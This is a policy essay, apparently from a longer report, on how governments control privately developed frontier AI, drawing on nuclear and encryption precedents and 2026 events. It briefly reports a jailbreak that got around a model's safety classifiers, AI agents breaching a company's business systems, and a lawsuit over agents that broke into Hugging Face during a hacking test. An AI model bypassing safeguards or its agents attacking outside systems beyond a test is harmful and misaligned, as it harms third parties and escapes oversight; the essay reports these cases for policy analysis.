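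Inventors can claim compensation, but the House Committee on Government Operations counted only 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, ten of which were denied. It also found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified. Even so, the system has a large gap, because it depends on inventors applying for patents and the Patent Office cannot review a method that a company keeps to itself.

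In 1978 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, had secrecy orders placed on two private encryption devices. It dropped both orders within months, after the inventors went to the press. By then university researchers were publishing important work on encryption, and companies wanted to sell it to banks. The government turned to export controls, treating encryption software as a weapon that no one could send abroad without a license.

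In practice, companies could export only weak encryption easily. The foreign version of Netscape's web browser used a 40-bit key, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher found one of these keys in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The American version used a 128-bit key, which would have taken about 300 trillion trillion times as long to find in the same way.

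Strong encryption spread abroad despite the export rules. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon left the country over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, which the rules didn't cover.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. The State Department refused permission for both, according to Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. Bernstein sued and won in a federal court, which held in 1996 that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case. In January 2000 the government relaxed the rules, and the Supreme Court never considered the question.

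Because of the controls, many people outside the United States used weak encryption for years. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force some websites to use the old export-grade encryption and then break it.

Encryption is a closer precedent for AI than the atomic bomb, because universities and companies already knew about encryption when the government tried to restrict it. But anyone with a personal computer could run the encryption program PGP, while a frontier model needs many expensive chips. The ideas behind AI can therefore spread as encryption did, but the ability to use them in frontier models spreads more slowly.

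### What a trade secret protects

A company's main legal protection for its knowledge is the trade secret. This differs from Restricted Data in several ways:

| | Restricted Data | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|
| What makes it secret | It falls within the legal definition | It is valuable because others don't know it, and the owner takes reasonable steps to hide it |
| If someone else works it out independently | It is still secret | They may use it and publish it |
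| Who decides who may see it | The government, through security clearances | The owner, through contracts |
| How the secrecy ends | The government declassifies it | The owner publishes it, or others find it out |

A company doesn't have to show that its secrecy helps anyone else. It can keep a method secret because the method is dangerous, profitable, or embarrassing to the company, and outsiders may not be able to tell which reason applies.

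Employees can carry much of this knowledge to a competitor. California, where most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters, won't enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a rival. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. People who leave aren't allowed to take files with them, but they still remember which experiments failed. Ordinary AI work requires no security clearance, so the government usually has no say in who learns these things or where those people work next.

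Trade secret law can punish theft after it happens. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft. Ding had copied files about Google's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies.

### What companies stopped disclosing

AI companies used to publish much more about their models. Stanford HAI reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and made that code open source for only four. In 2020 the two groups were about equal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) several of their largest models have, how much data they were trained on or how long the training took. Outsiders can still estimate the computing power used.

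The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, according to United Nations University's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*. The 2025 edition had revised questions and new companies, so a company might have scored lower without changing its practices. But the figures on training code also show disclosure falling, over a longer period.

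Company secrecy hides a model's faults from the public better than it hides the model's abilities from competitors. A rival can buy access to a model, test it, and train another model to imitate its answers, a method called distillation. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled one of OpenAI's models. But a company's safety claims are much harder for outside researchers to check if they can't see the training data or code.

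### Two breaches in October 2026

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the risk and broken the rules for outside security testers. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

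The same month, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026), OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty.

No one has reported that either incident exposed a model. The incidents are weak evidence of how well the two companies guard their weights, which they presumably protect better than salary records or a meeting room. But a conversation between executives may reveal research plans, and a competitor who knows which approach worked can save a lot of time and money.

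Foreign intelligence services are much harder to defend against. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes five security levels that researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, proposed for AI. The highest is meant to withstand organizations with 1,000 or more people, who could recruit employees, tamper with hardware and spend years on one operation. Companies would have to monitor staff continuously and use computers with no connection to outside networks. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, says that only small groups would have to work this way, because most research doesn't require direct access to the full weights. But these measures would protect the weights only while they were in storage. Nobody yet has a reliable way to stop users from extracting sensitive information from a model connected to the internet.

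### Should the government classify AI research?

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) discusses letting federal agencies classify dangerous AI research even when private researchers do it. Mark and Scher compare chips to uranium and better algorithms to nuclear physics. Better algorithms may let developers build dangerous models with fewer or more ordinary chips, so controlling chips might not be enough. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, but he and Mark take the legal objections seriously.

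The main objection to stopping publication in advance is that it is a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1979 it could point to a weapon that everyone knew could destroy a city. It would have much more trouble proving that one paper on AI training methods would lead to a disaster.

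The First Amendment may protect different parts of an AI system differently. Mark and Scher think it probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them, but not model weights, which nobody reads as a message. According to another Lawfare article, language models themselves have a clear claim to be pure speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats the question as open and recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system for weights. If Mark and Scher are right, the government could stop a company from publishing its weights much more easily than it could stop a researcher from explaining how to train a similar model.

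A classification law would also have to define what it covers. Congress couldn't separate basic nuclear science from technical information in 1946, so it restricted both. It could do that because nearly all the work was already secret and inside a government project. A rule covering "all data on training frontier models" would classify the daily work of thousands of people without clearances. Background checks can take months or years, and by one measure nearly half of top AI researchers come from China. The rule also wouldn't bind researchers working in China. I therefore expect narrow rules, on topics such as using AI to design biological weapons, to work better than an AI version of Restricted Data.

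Secrecy can do harm even when it works. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the failed attempts to put nuclear technology under international control after World War II. According to Hatz, they argue that secrecy can badly damage deliberation inside organizations and undermine the trust that countries need to cooperate. They also blame Cold War tensions and concerns about sovereignty, so it is hard to say how much difference openness would have made. The AEC's handling of its reactor cooling tests also supports the point about deliberation. The commission withheld the results, which delayed criticism from people who might have found the problem sooner.

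The argument applies to companies too, since one laboratory may discover a dangerous fault that its rivals' models share. But some kinds of openness can increase danger. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams often took more risks when they knew how capable they and their rivals were. This is a reason to share safety methods and accident reports more freely than information about who is ahead.

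### What California and the European Union require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks that covers how they protect unreleased model weights, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of a catastrophic danger.

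Companies can remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. They must report incidents, but the theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. The state might have no record of a spy who copied a model and kept quiet about it. A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued over that law in December 2025, arguing that it takes the company's trade secrets and violates its right to free speech.

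The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. On request, they must also give the EU's AI Office details such as the number of parameters, the computing power used and the length of training. The Office can therefore obtain facts that the largest American developers have stopped publishing, but it must keep trade secrets confidential. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice counts the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident and gives developers five days to make a first report.

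These laws give regulators more information than the public gets, which is a reasonable compromise if the regulators have enough experts to use the information. In the United States, courts may strike down parts of these laws. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that compulsory disclosure may itself violate the First Amendment. An American government could therefore face constitutional limits on requiring AI companies to disclose information, as well as on stopping them from publishing it.

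### Which aims of nuclear secrecy still work

Private leadership makes it harder to keep scientific ideas inside one country, because companies hire from each other and sell products that reveal what is possible. A company that needs investors and customers would also struggle to hide a program as large as the Manhattan Project, though it could keep a single model secret for a while. Even in 1946, a Senate committee expected nuclear secrecy to give only temporary protection, because other countries could make the same discoveries. Secrecy about AI will probably give protection for less time.

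Companies and governments both want to prevent the theft of model weights. A theft could cost the company a lot of money, so it has good reason to protect them. But the company will weigh the cost of security against its own losses, not the harm to national security, so it may spend too little to keep out a foreign intelligence service. The government could pay for part of that security or require it by law.

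Officials can still classify what the military does with AI and require clearances for company employees who work on it. They can also restrict foreign access to a commercial model, as the export order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed. But they no longer have the knowledge of the work that the Atomic Energy Commission had. The commission owned the laboratories and could read their reports, while officials today learn mostly what companies choose to tell them or what a law requires companies to disclose. The public may know even less. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the administration had not published its own framework for AI models.

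## How governments control AI they do not own

American officials can take a frontier model off the market, even though they may know less about such models than the companies that build them. The Commerce Department did this to Anthropic in June 2026. It used an export law because the government owned no part of the company and had no AI licensing law.

### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it for defensive work.

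Researchers at Amazon, a large shareholder in Anthropic and one of its suppliers, found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign person could have access to either model. The rule also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane.

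Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. It could block foreign users only by blocking everyone, so a restriction on foreign users became a worldwide recall.

The two sides disagreed about the danger, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor flaws, all previously known. Anthropic later tested other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same demonstration of an attack. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

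Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but other laboratories could easily have repeated its tests. The government had told the company about its evidence only verbally, and its letter gave no details of the danger.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it immediately require one company to get a license, without the usual public rulemaking. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* therefore does not consider the tool new, but it calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

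Lutnick cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might help military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither clearly fits the order, which was broad enough to exclude people such as a Canadian accountant.

The harder problem is what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

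- **The model weights.** These fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them. A rule on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the fault.
- **The model's answers.** Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes instructions for a cyberattack. Most answers contain nothing of the kind.
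- **Access to the running model.** The order appeared to cover this, and it is the weakest fit.

The US Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

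The Commerce Department could respond that access lets users take the technology through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives a reason to doubt that this argument would succeed. The rules don't treat showing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can, with enough effort, work backward from the program to its source code.

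An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, leaving the legal question open. According to S&P Global (2026), the Commerce official in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to.

### How the controls ended

On June 26 Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for that model. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and customers regained access to Fable the next day, after 18 days without it.

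Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government that it would look for and deal with security risks, work with officials on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, it also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

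Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for bringing it back and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. By contrast, a rocket company has a legal right to appeal if the government halts its launches.

### Executive Order 14409 and the secret framework

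Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which seemed to rule out anything of the kind. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary system for "covered frontier models." The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

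The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several weaknesses in the order. Developers can decline to take part, 30 days may be too short to find every danger, and the order provided no new money. Storing sensitive details of many companies' models on federal computers could also attract spies.

The administration finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and places no restrictions on open models after release. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records and got 132 pages in September, nearly all blacked out, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to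 Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House declined in early November to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group.

The same month, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center is supposed to be independent. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a delay reflects the center's test results or a political decision.

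OpenAI's next release showed how the voluntary system might work. On June 26 the company launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had planned an open launch but officials had asked for a limited one. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

The policy analyst Adam Conner calls the result de facto licensing in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step created a license, but that officials now influence the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order. The center is a liberal think tank that often criticizes President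 Trump, but others reached the same conclusion, including the journalist Lee (2026) in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*.

The label fits the summer of 2026 fairly well, though the evidence comes mainly from two companies' experience. A better test would be a company that refused a request and released its model anyway. Licensing also usually gives a company the right to operate once it meets the conditions. Anthropic worked with the government on testing before releasing Fable, but it lost the model three days after the release.

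### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The government was already fighting Anthropic in court over a different kind of control. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused any restrictions.

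A government that dislikes an AI company's terms can buy from another supplier. The Pentagon went further with Anthropic and designated it a supply-chain risk, a label no American company had received before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). In late February and early March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defense contractors from any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

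Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), one designation rested on a law about defense purchasing and the other on a law about purchasing across the government.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the defense designation temporarily in March and permanently on August 27. She wrote that the government's record justifying its actions was "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026)). The law firm Jones Walker identifies three grounds for the ruling, each sufficient by itself: the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment; it had in effect permanently banned the company from federal work without first giving it notice and a hearing; and Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the defense purchasing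 law, in a decision that was also arbitrary. MeriTalk noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., gave more weight to military needs. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic's lawyer argued that Hegseth should have tried something less drastic, such as not buying the model (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The court upheld the designation 2 to 1 on September 25. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic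 has asked the full court to rehear the case.

That reasoning could apply to any company that keeps control of a model it sells to the military. The armed services own their F-35s, but a customer of a closed AI model usually does not own the model, and the developer can update it or limit its use. If that control is a security risk, every frontier developer poses it, but the Pentagon applied the label only to the developer that had refused its terms.

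The dispute also shows how little the Pentagon's purchases matter to an AI company. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, a little more than the company now takes in each day, so Anthropic could easily bear losing it. The ban on business with defense contractors was much more dangerous, because Anthropic does business with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all work for the Pentagon.

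### Three bills in Congress

As of December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals that would give the government clearer power to stop a model. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared them that day in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | What the government could stop | Other main features |
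|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A model it finds dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Any advanced model it has not yet approved | Approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | A dangerous model, or growth in capabilities above a set pace | Government evaluators inside companies; developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders |

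If the regulator does nothing, a company could release its model under the FRONTIER Act but would have to wait under the MONITOR Act. Requiring approval is safer if evaluators are slow or short of staff, but it lets an administration hold up a company it dislikes without giving a reason. Conner therefore wants any power to restrict models to come with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

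Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act would directly limit the pace of development or closely oversee companies from the inside, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, by which time companies may have replaced their current models several times. None of the three had become law, and the draft SAFE AI Act had only one Republican backer.

### California's suit against OpenAI

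States can act without waiting for Congress. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July attack in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents took part. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

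A government can sue an AI developer without having an AI regulator. If California wins, other developers will learn that a court may hold them responsible for what their agents do, and they will have a financial reason to isolate their tests properly. The case may also force OpenAI to hand over internal records that no one else could obtain.

But a court can usually act only after something has gone wrong, and it may take years. It must also decide what safeguards were reasonable at a time when few companies had run tests like this one. Liability works best for accidents like the one at Hugging Face, where someone is alive to sue and the harm is small enough that the company can pay the damages.

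### Proposals for public ownership

Some people think these controls will never be enough. In November 2024 the leading recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people at most intellectual work).

Under the commission's proposal, Congress would fund long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon would give their orders its highest priority rating, so that suppliers had to fill them first. The companies would still own their models, which makes the proposal less like the Manhattan Project than its name suggests. The program would be state-led only if the government also chose what the companies built.

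In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a broader case for government control. He predicted that the American government would be running a project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, probably in partnership with the companies. He argued that a start-up could not protect its model weights from Chinese intelligence, and that a private chief executive should not command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. Better security rules might answer the first argument, but the second is about legitimacy and would apply even if the companies were perfectly secure.

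In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis expected a more gradual process. They argued that the US government would add controls over security, staff and releases as needed, but leave the companies in private hands because they work faster that way. The events of 2026 fit this forecast well. The government obtained early access to new models, a say in who could use them and the power to withdraw one, without buying shares in the companies.

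Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes even controls much milder than nationalization. He has long argued that innovation depends on people being free to try things without permission, and that sweeping government power over computing would be a danger in itself. This is a strong objection to one agency controlling all AI, but a weaker one to the narrower power to stop a particular model, which is similar to the power regulators already have over drugs and aircraft.

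### What a takeover would require

Cost is the most obvious obstacle. The table compares the valuations of the two most valuable AI developers with large sums that Congress has approved. The figures are not adjusted for inflation.

| Item | Amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, through 1946 | 2.2 |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | 25.4 |
| CHIPS Act money for semiconductors, 2022 | 52.7 |
| Bank rescue fund, 2008 (authorized) | 700 |
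| OpenAI, valuation sought in November 2026 | 1,250 |
| Anthropic, value after its first day of trading | about 1,750 |

Adjusted for inflation, the first two figures would be more than ten times larger but still far below either company's value. Together the two companies are worth about $3 trillion, while Congress appropriated about $1.8 trillion in 2024 for everything from the armed forces to national parks. Neither company's value includes the hyperscalers' data centers, on which both companies depend.

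The net cost might be lower, since the government would own businesses with large revenues and could sell them later. It could also buy only part of them. In 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, but the same share of OpenAI and Anthropic would cost about $300 billion. Control without ownership could cost even less. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors has no claim on the company's profits, so Congress might give a public body a similar right to elect directors without buying out the shareholders. The shareholders would almost certainly sue if their shares lost value.

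Under the commission's plan, the government would not have to buy AI companies, but it would need very large contracts to influence them. Anthropic alone has promised its suppliers about $900 billion, so spending a few billion dollars a year would give the government no more influence than an ordinary customer has.

The law also makes a quick takeover harder. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress. Congress could give a president that authority over AI, as it had for the railroads before 1917. Soft nationalization is faster because it relies on existing laws, but the California ruling and the doubts about the June letter show how easily officials can go beyond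 those laws.

Keeping the staff might be even harder. No law can make researchers stay, and OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 that threatening to leave together could reverse a decision about who ran the company. Federal salaries are a small fraction of what leading AI researchers earn. The government could avoid its own pay limits by hiring contractors, as it did at Hanford, but security clearance requirements would still exclude many of the foreign researchers American laboratories depend on. Some employees might welcome public control, especially those who have called for a slower pace, but others left academic or government work to avoid it.

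One objection to merging the leading AI laboratories is that it would concentrate power, which more money would not prevent. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argued that a merger would remove the checks that rivals place on one another. A single project might guard its secrets better, but it would also attract more spies. They tentatively concluded that a merger would do more harm than good.

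In the supply-chain case, a federal judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for what it said about the military's use of its product. An administration willing to do that to a supplier might use models it owned against its critics. Private ownership offers limited protection, since managers can abuse powerful models too, but Anthropic was at least able to refuse and then go to court.

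### How China steers private laboratories

China's leading developers are also mostly private. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Moonshot raised money from investors, and Alibaba is a listed company. The Chinese government influences them with tools that the US government lacks or seldom uses.

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The rules require content to reflect "core socialist values." This is overt licensing, though its main purpose is political control of what models write.

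Chinese state funds invest in thousands of AI firms, and a national AI fund began in 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). State bodies have also bought stakes of about 1% in important subsidiaries of internet companies. At ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, the stake came with a board seat. Most large private firms have a Communist Party committee. Outsiders can rarely see how much these committees influence research, and a committee's presence alone is weak evidence that the Party directs it.

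**Staff.** The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States, fearing they would reveal secrets. Some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. The American government would find it very difficult to impose such limits on people who hold no security clearance.

Chinese officials, seeking independence from American suppliers, have pressed companies to buy domestic chips even when Nvidia's were available. According to the Financial Times, DeepSeek tried in 2025, with official encouragement, to train a model on Huawei's chips, but lost time to persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia's for training.

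Private firms in China also know how much power the government has over them. In November 2020, regulators stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized them in public. The sale would have been the largest in history at the time. Unlike Anthropic in the United States, Ma had no realistic prospect of challenging his government in court.

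China has not nationalized its AI laboratories. The simplest explanation is that the government gets much of what it wants without owning them, and that DeepSeek's success surprised officials as well as foreigners. The state already owns banks, railroads and oil companies, so it has no ideological objection to public ownership. Its restraint with AI suggests that it sees some advantage in private management.

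### The claim that the state always takes over

Supporters of nationalization often argue that every strategic technology eventually comes under state authority. The precedents support this if "authority" means the legal power to set rules and stop dangerous work. Governments gained that power over railroads, reactors, rockets, new drugs and chemical plants, though sometimes only after many years.

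Britain nationalized its railroads, but in the United States railroads, nuclear power and space launch all moved from government control to private management. Public ownership was most durable where the government was the only customer, as it was for nuclear weapons. Frontier AI differs from nuclear weapons in this respect because it has more than a billion users.

Encryption is the clearest exception even to the weaker version of the claim, because the American government relaxed its export controls on encryption software in 2000, after the software had spread. The Pentagon also lost much of its influence over chipmakers as their commercial sales grew, but about half a century later the government used export controls to decide which of their chips could go to China.

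Governments can probably keep authority over the parts of AI that stay in a few known places, such as data centers and closed models. Lutnick could recall Fable because it ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, but he could not have recalled an open model after people had downloaded the weights. Axios reports that the administration has considered measures against Chinese open models, including limits on American companies that host them, but these would restrict only lawful use inside the United States. The Chinese government also can't take back models that its own laboratories have already released, though it can stop them from publishing their next ones.

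## Arms control when companies hold the technology

Neither the United States nor China can recall the other's models, so a limit that holds in both countries needs an agreement between them. Only states can make treaties, and an AI treaty would mostly cover things that companies own. Governments have often signed treaties about private property, so company ownership is less of an obstacle than it sounds.

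### From a treaty to a company's duty

An AI treaty would apply to companies the way the Chemical Weapons Convention does, through laws that each government passes at home. A company that broke those laws would face its own country's courts, while its government would be accountable to the other states in the treaty.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for its companies' activities in space and requires it to authorize and supervise them. The United States meets this duty partly by licensing launches, including SpaceX's. Klyman and Piliero suggest a similar rule for AI, under which a country would answer for a catastrophe that its companies' systems caused. That would give governments a reason to supervise their developers. But if a company trained a model in one country and ran it in another, and someone in a third used it for an attack, it would be hard to say which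 country was responsible.

Constitutions can also limit the laws that carry out a treaty. American officials who enforce the chemical weapons treaty must get a warrant if a company refuses to let inspectors in, and courts might rule that some compulsory disclosures about AI violate free speech.

### Warheads and reactor fuel

Treaties on nuclear warheads mostly cover weapons that governments own. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, and inspectors from each country visited the other's military bases. Fujimoto and Benz note that it expired in February 2026. But missile treaties have also affected private companies. Under a 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles, Soviet and later Russian inspectors spent 13 years watching the gates of a Utah plant where the company Hercules had made rocket motors.

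The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) deals with private companies much more often. Its safeguards are checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, whoever owns it.

A company that runs a reactor keeps records of its fuel, and its government reports the totals to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the reports with their own counts and measurements, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. They aim to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. Private utilities run most of Japan's reactors under these rules.

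Safeguards worked badly when a government concealed its activities. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons program, partly at a site they had visited regularly to check the material Iraq declared. Since 1997 the agency has offered a stronger agreement that lets inspectors ask for more information and visit undeclared places, but each state decides whether to accept it.

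### The plan for international ownership

The first American plan for controlling nuclear technology went much further than inspection. In March 1946 a panel advising the State Department proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research, under license. Three of the panel's five members were executives at General Electric, Monsanto and New Jersey's telephone company.

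The panel thought inspection alone would fail because the same plant could serve peaceful or military purposes, and inspectors would have to guess its owner's intentions. If no one but the authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June. He added a provision that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first and refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without the Soviets.

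Hatz reviews researchers' explanations for the failure of the Baruch Plan. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe blame secrecy, Cold War tensions and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the plan with the NPT, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

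In 1946, the American government also owned every plant it was proposing to hand over. To make the same offer for AI, it would first have to take over companies worth trillions of dollars. The plan's reasoning about intentions still applies, since the same data center can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

### What changes when companies lead

A government can declare only what it knows about. A utility needs a license for its reactor, so the regulator knows the fuel is there. Until recently, governments learned of a new AI model when its developer announced it or chose to tell them. A government could therefore sign a declaration in good faith that was wrong. Its rivals would struggle to tell a mistake from cheating, and a government that was cheating could blame a company.

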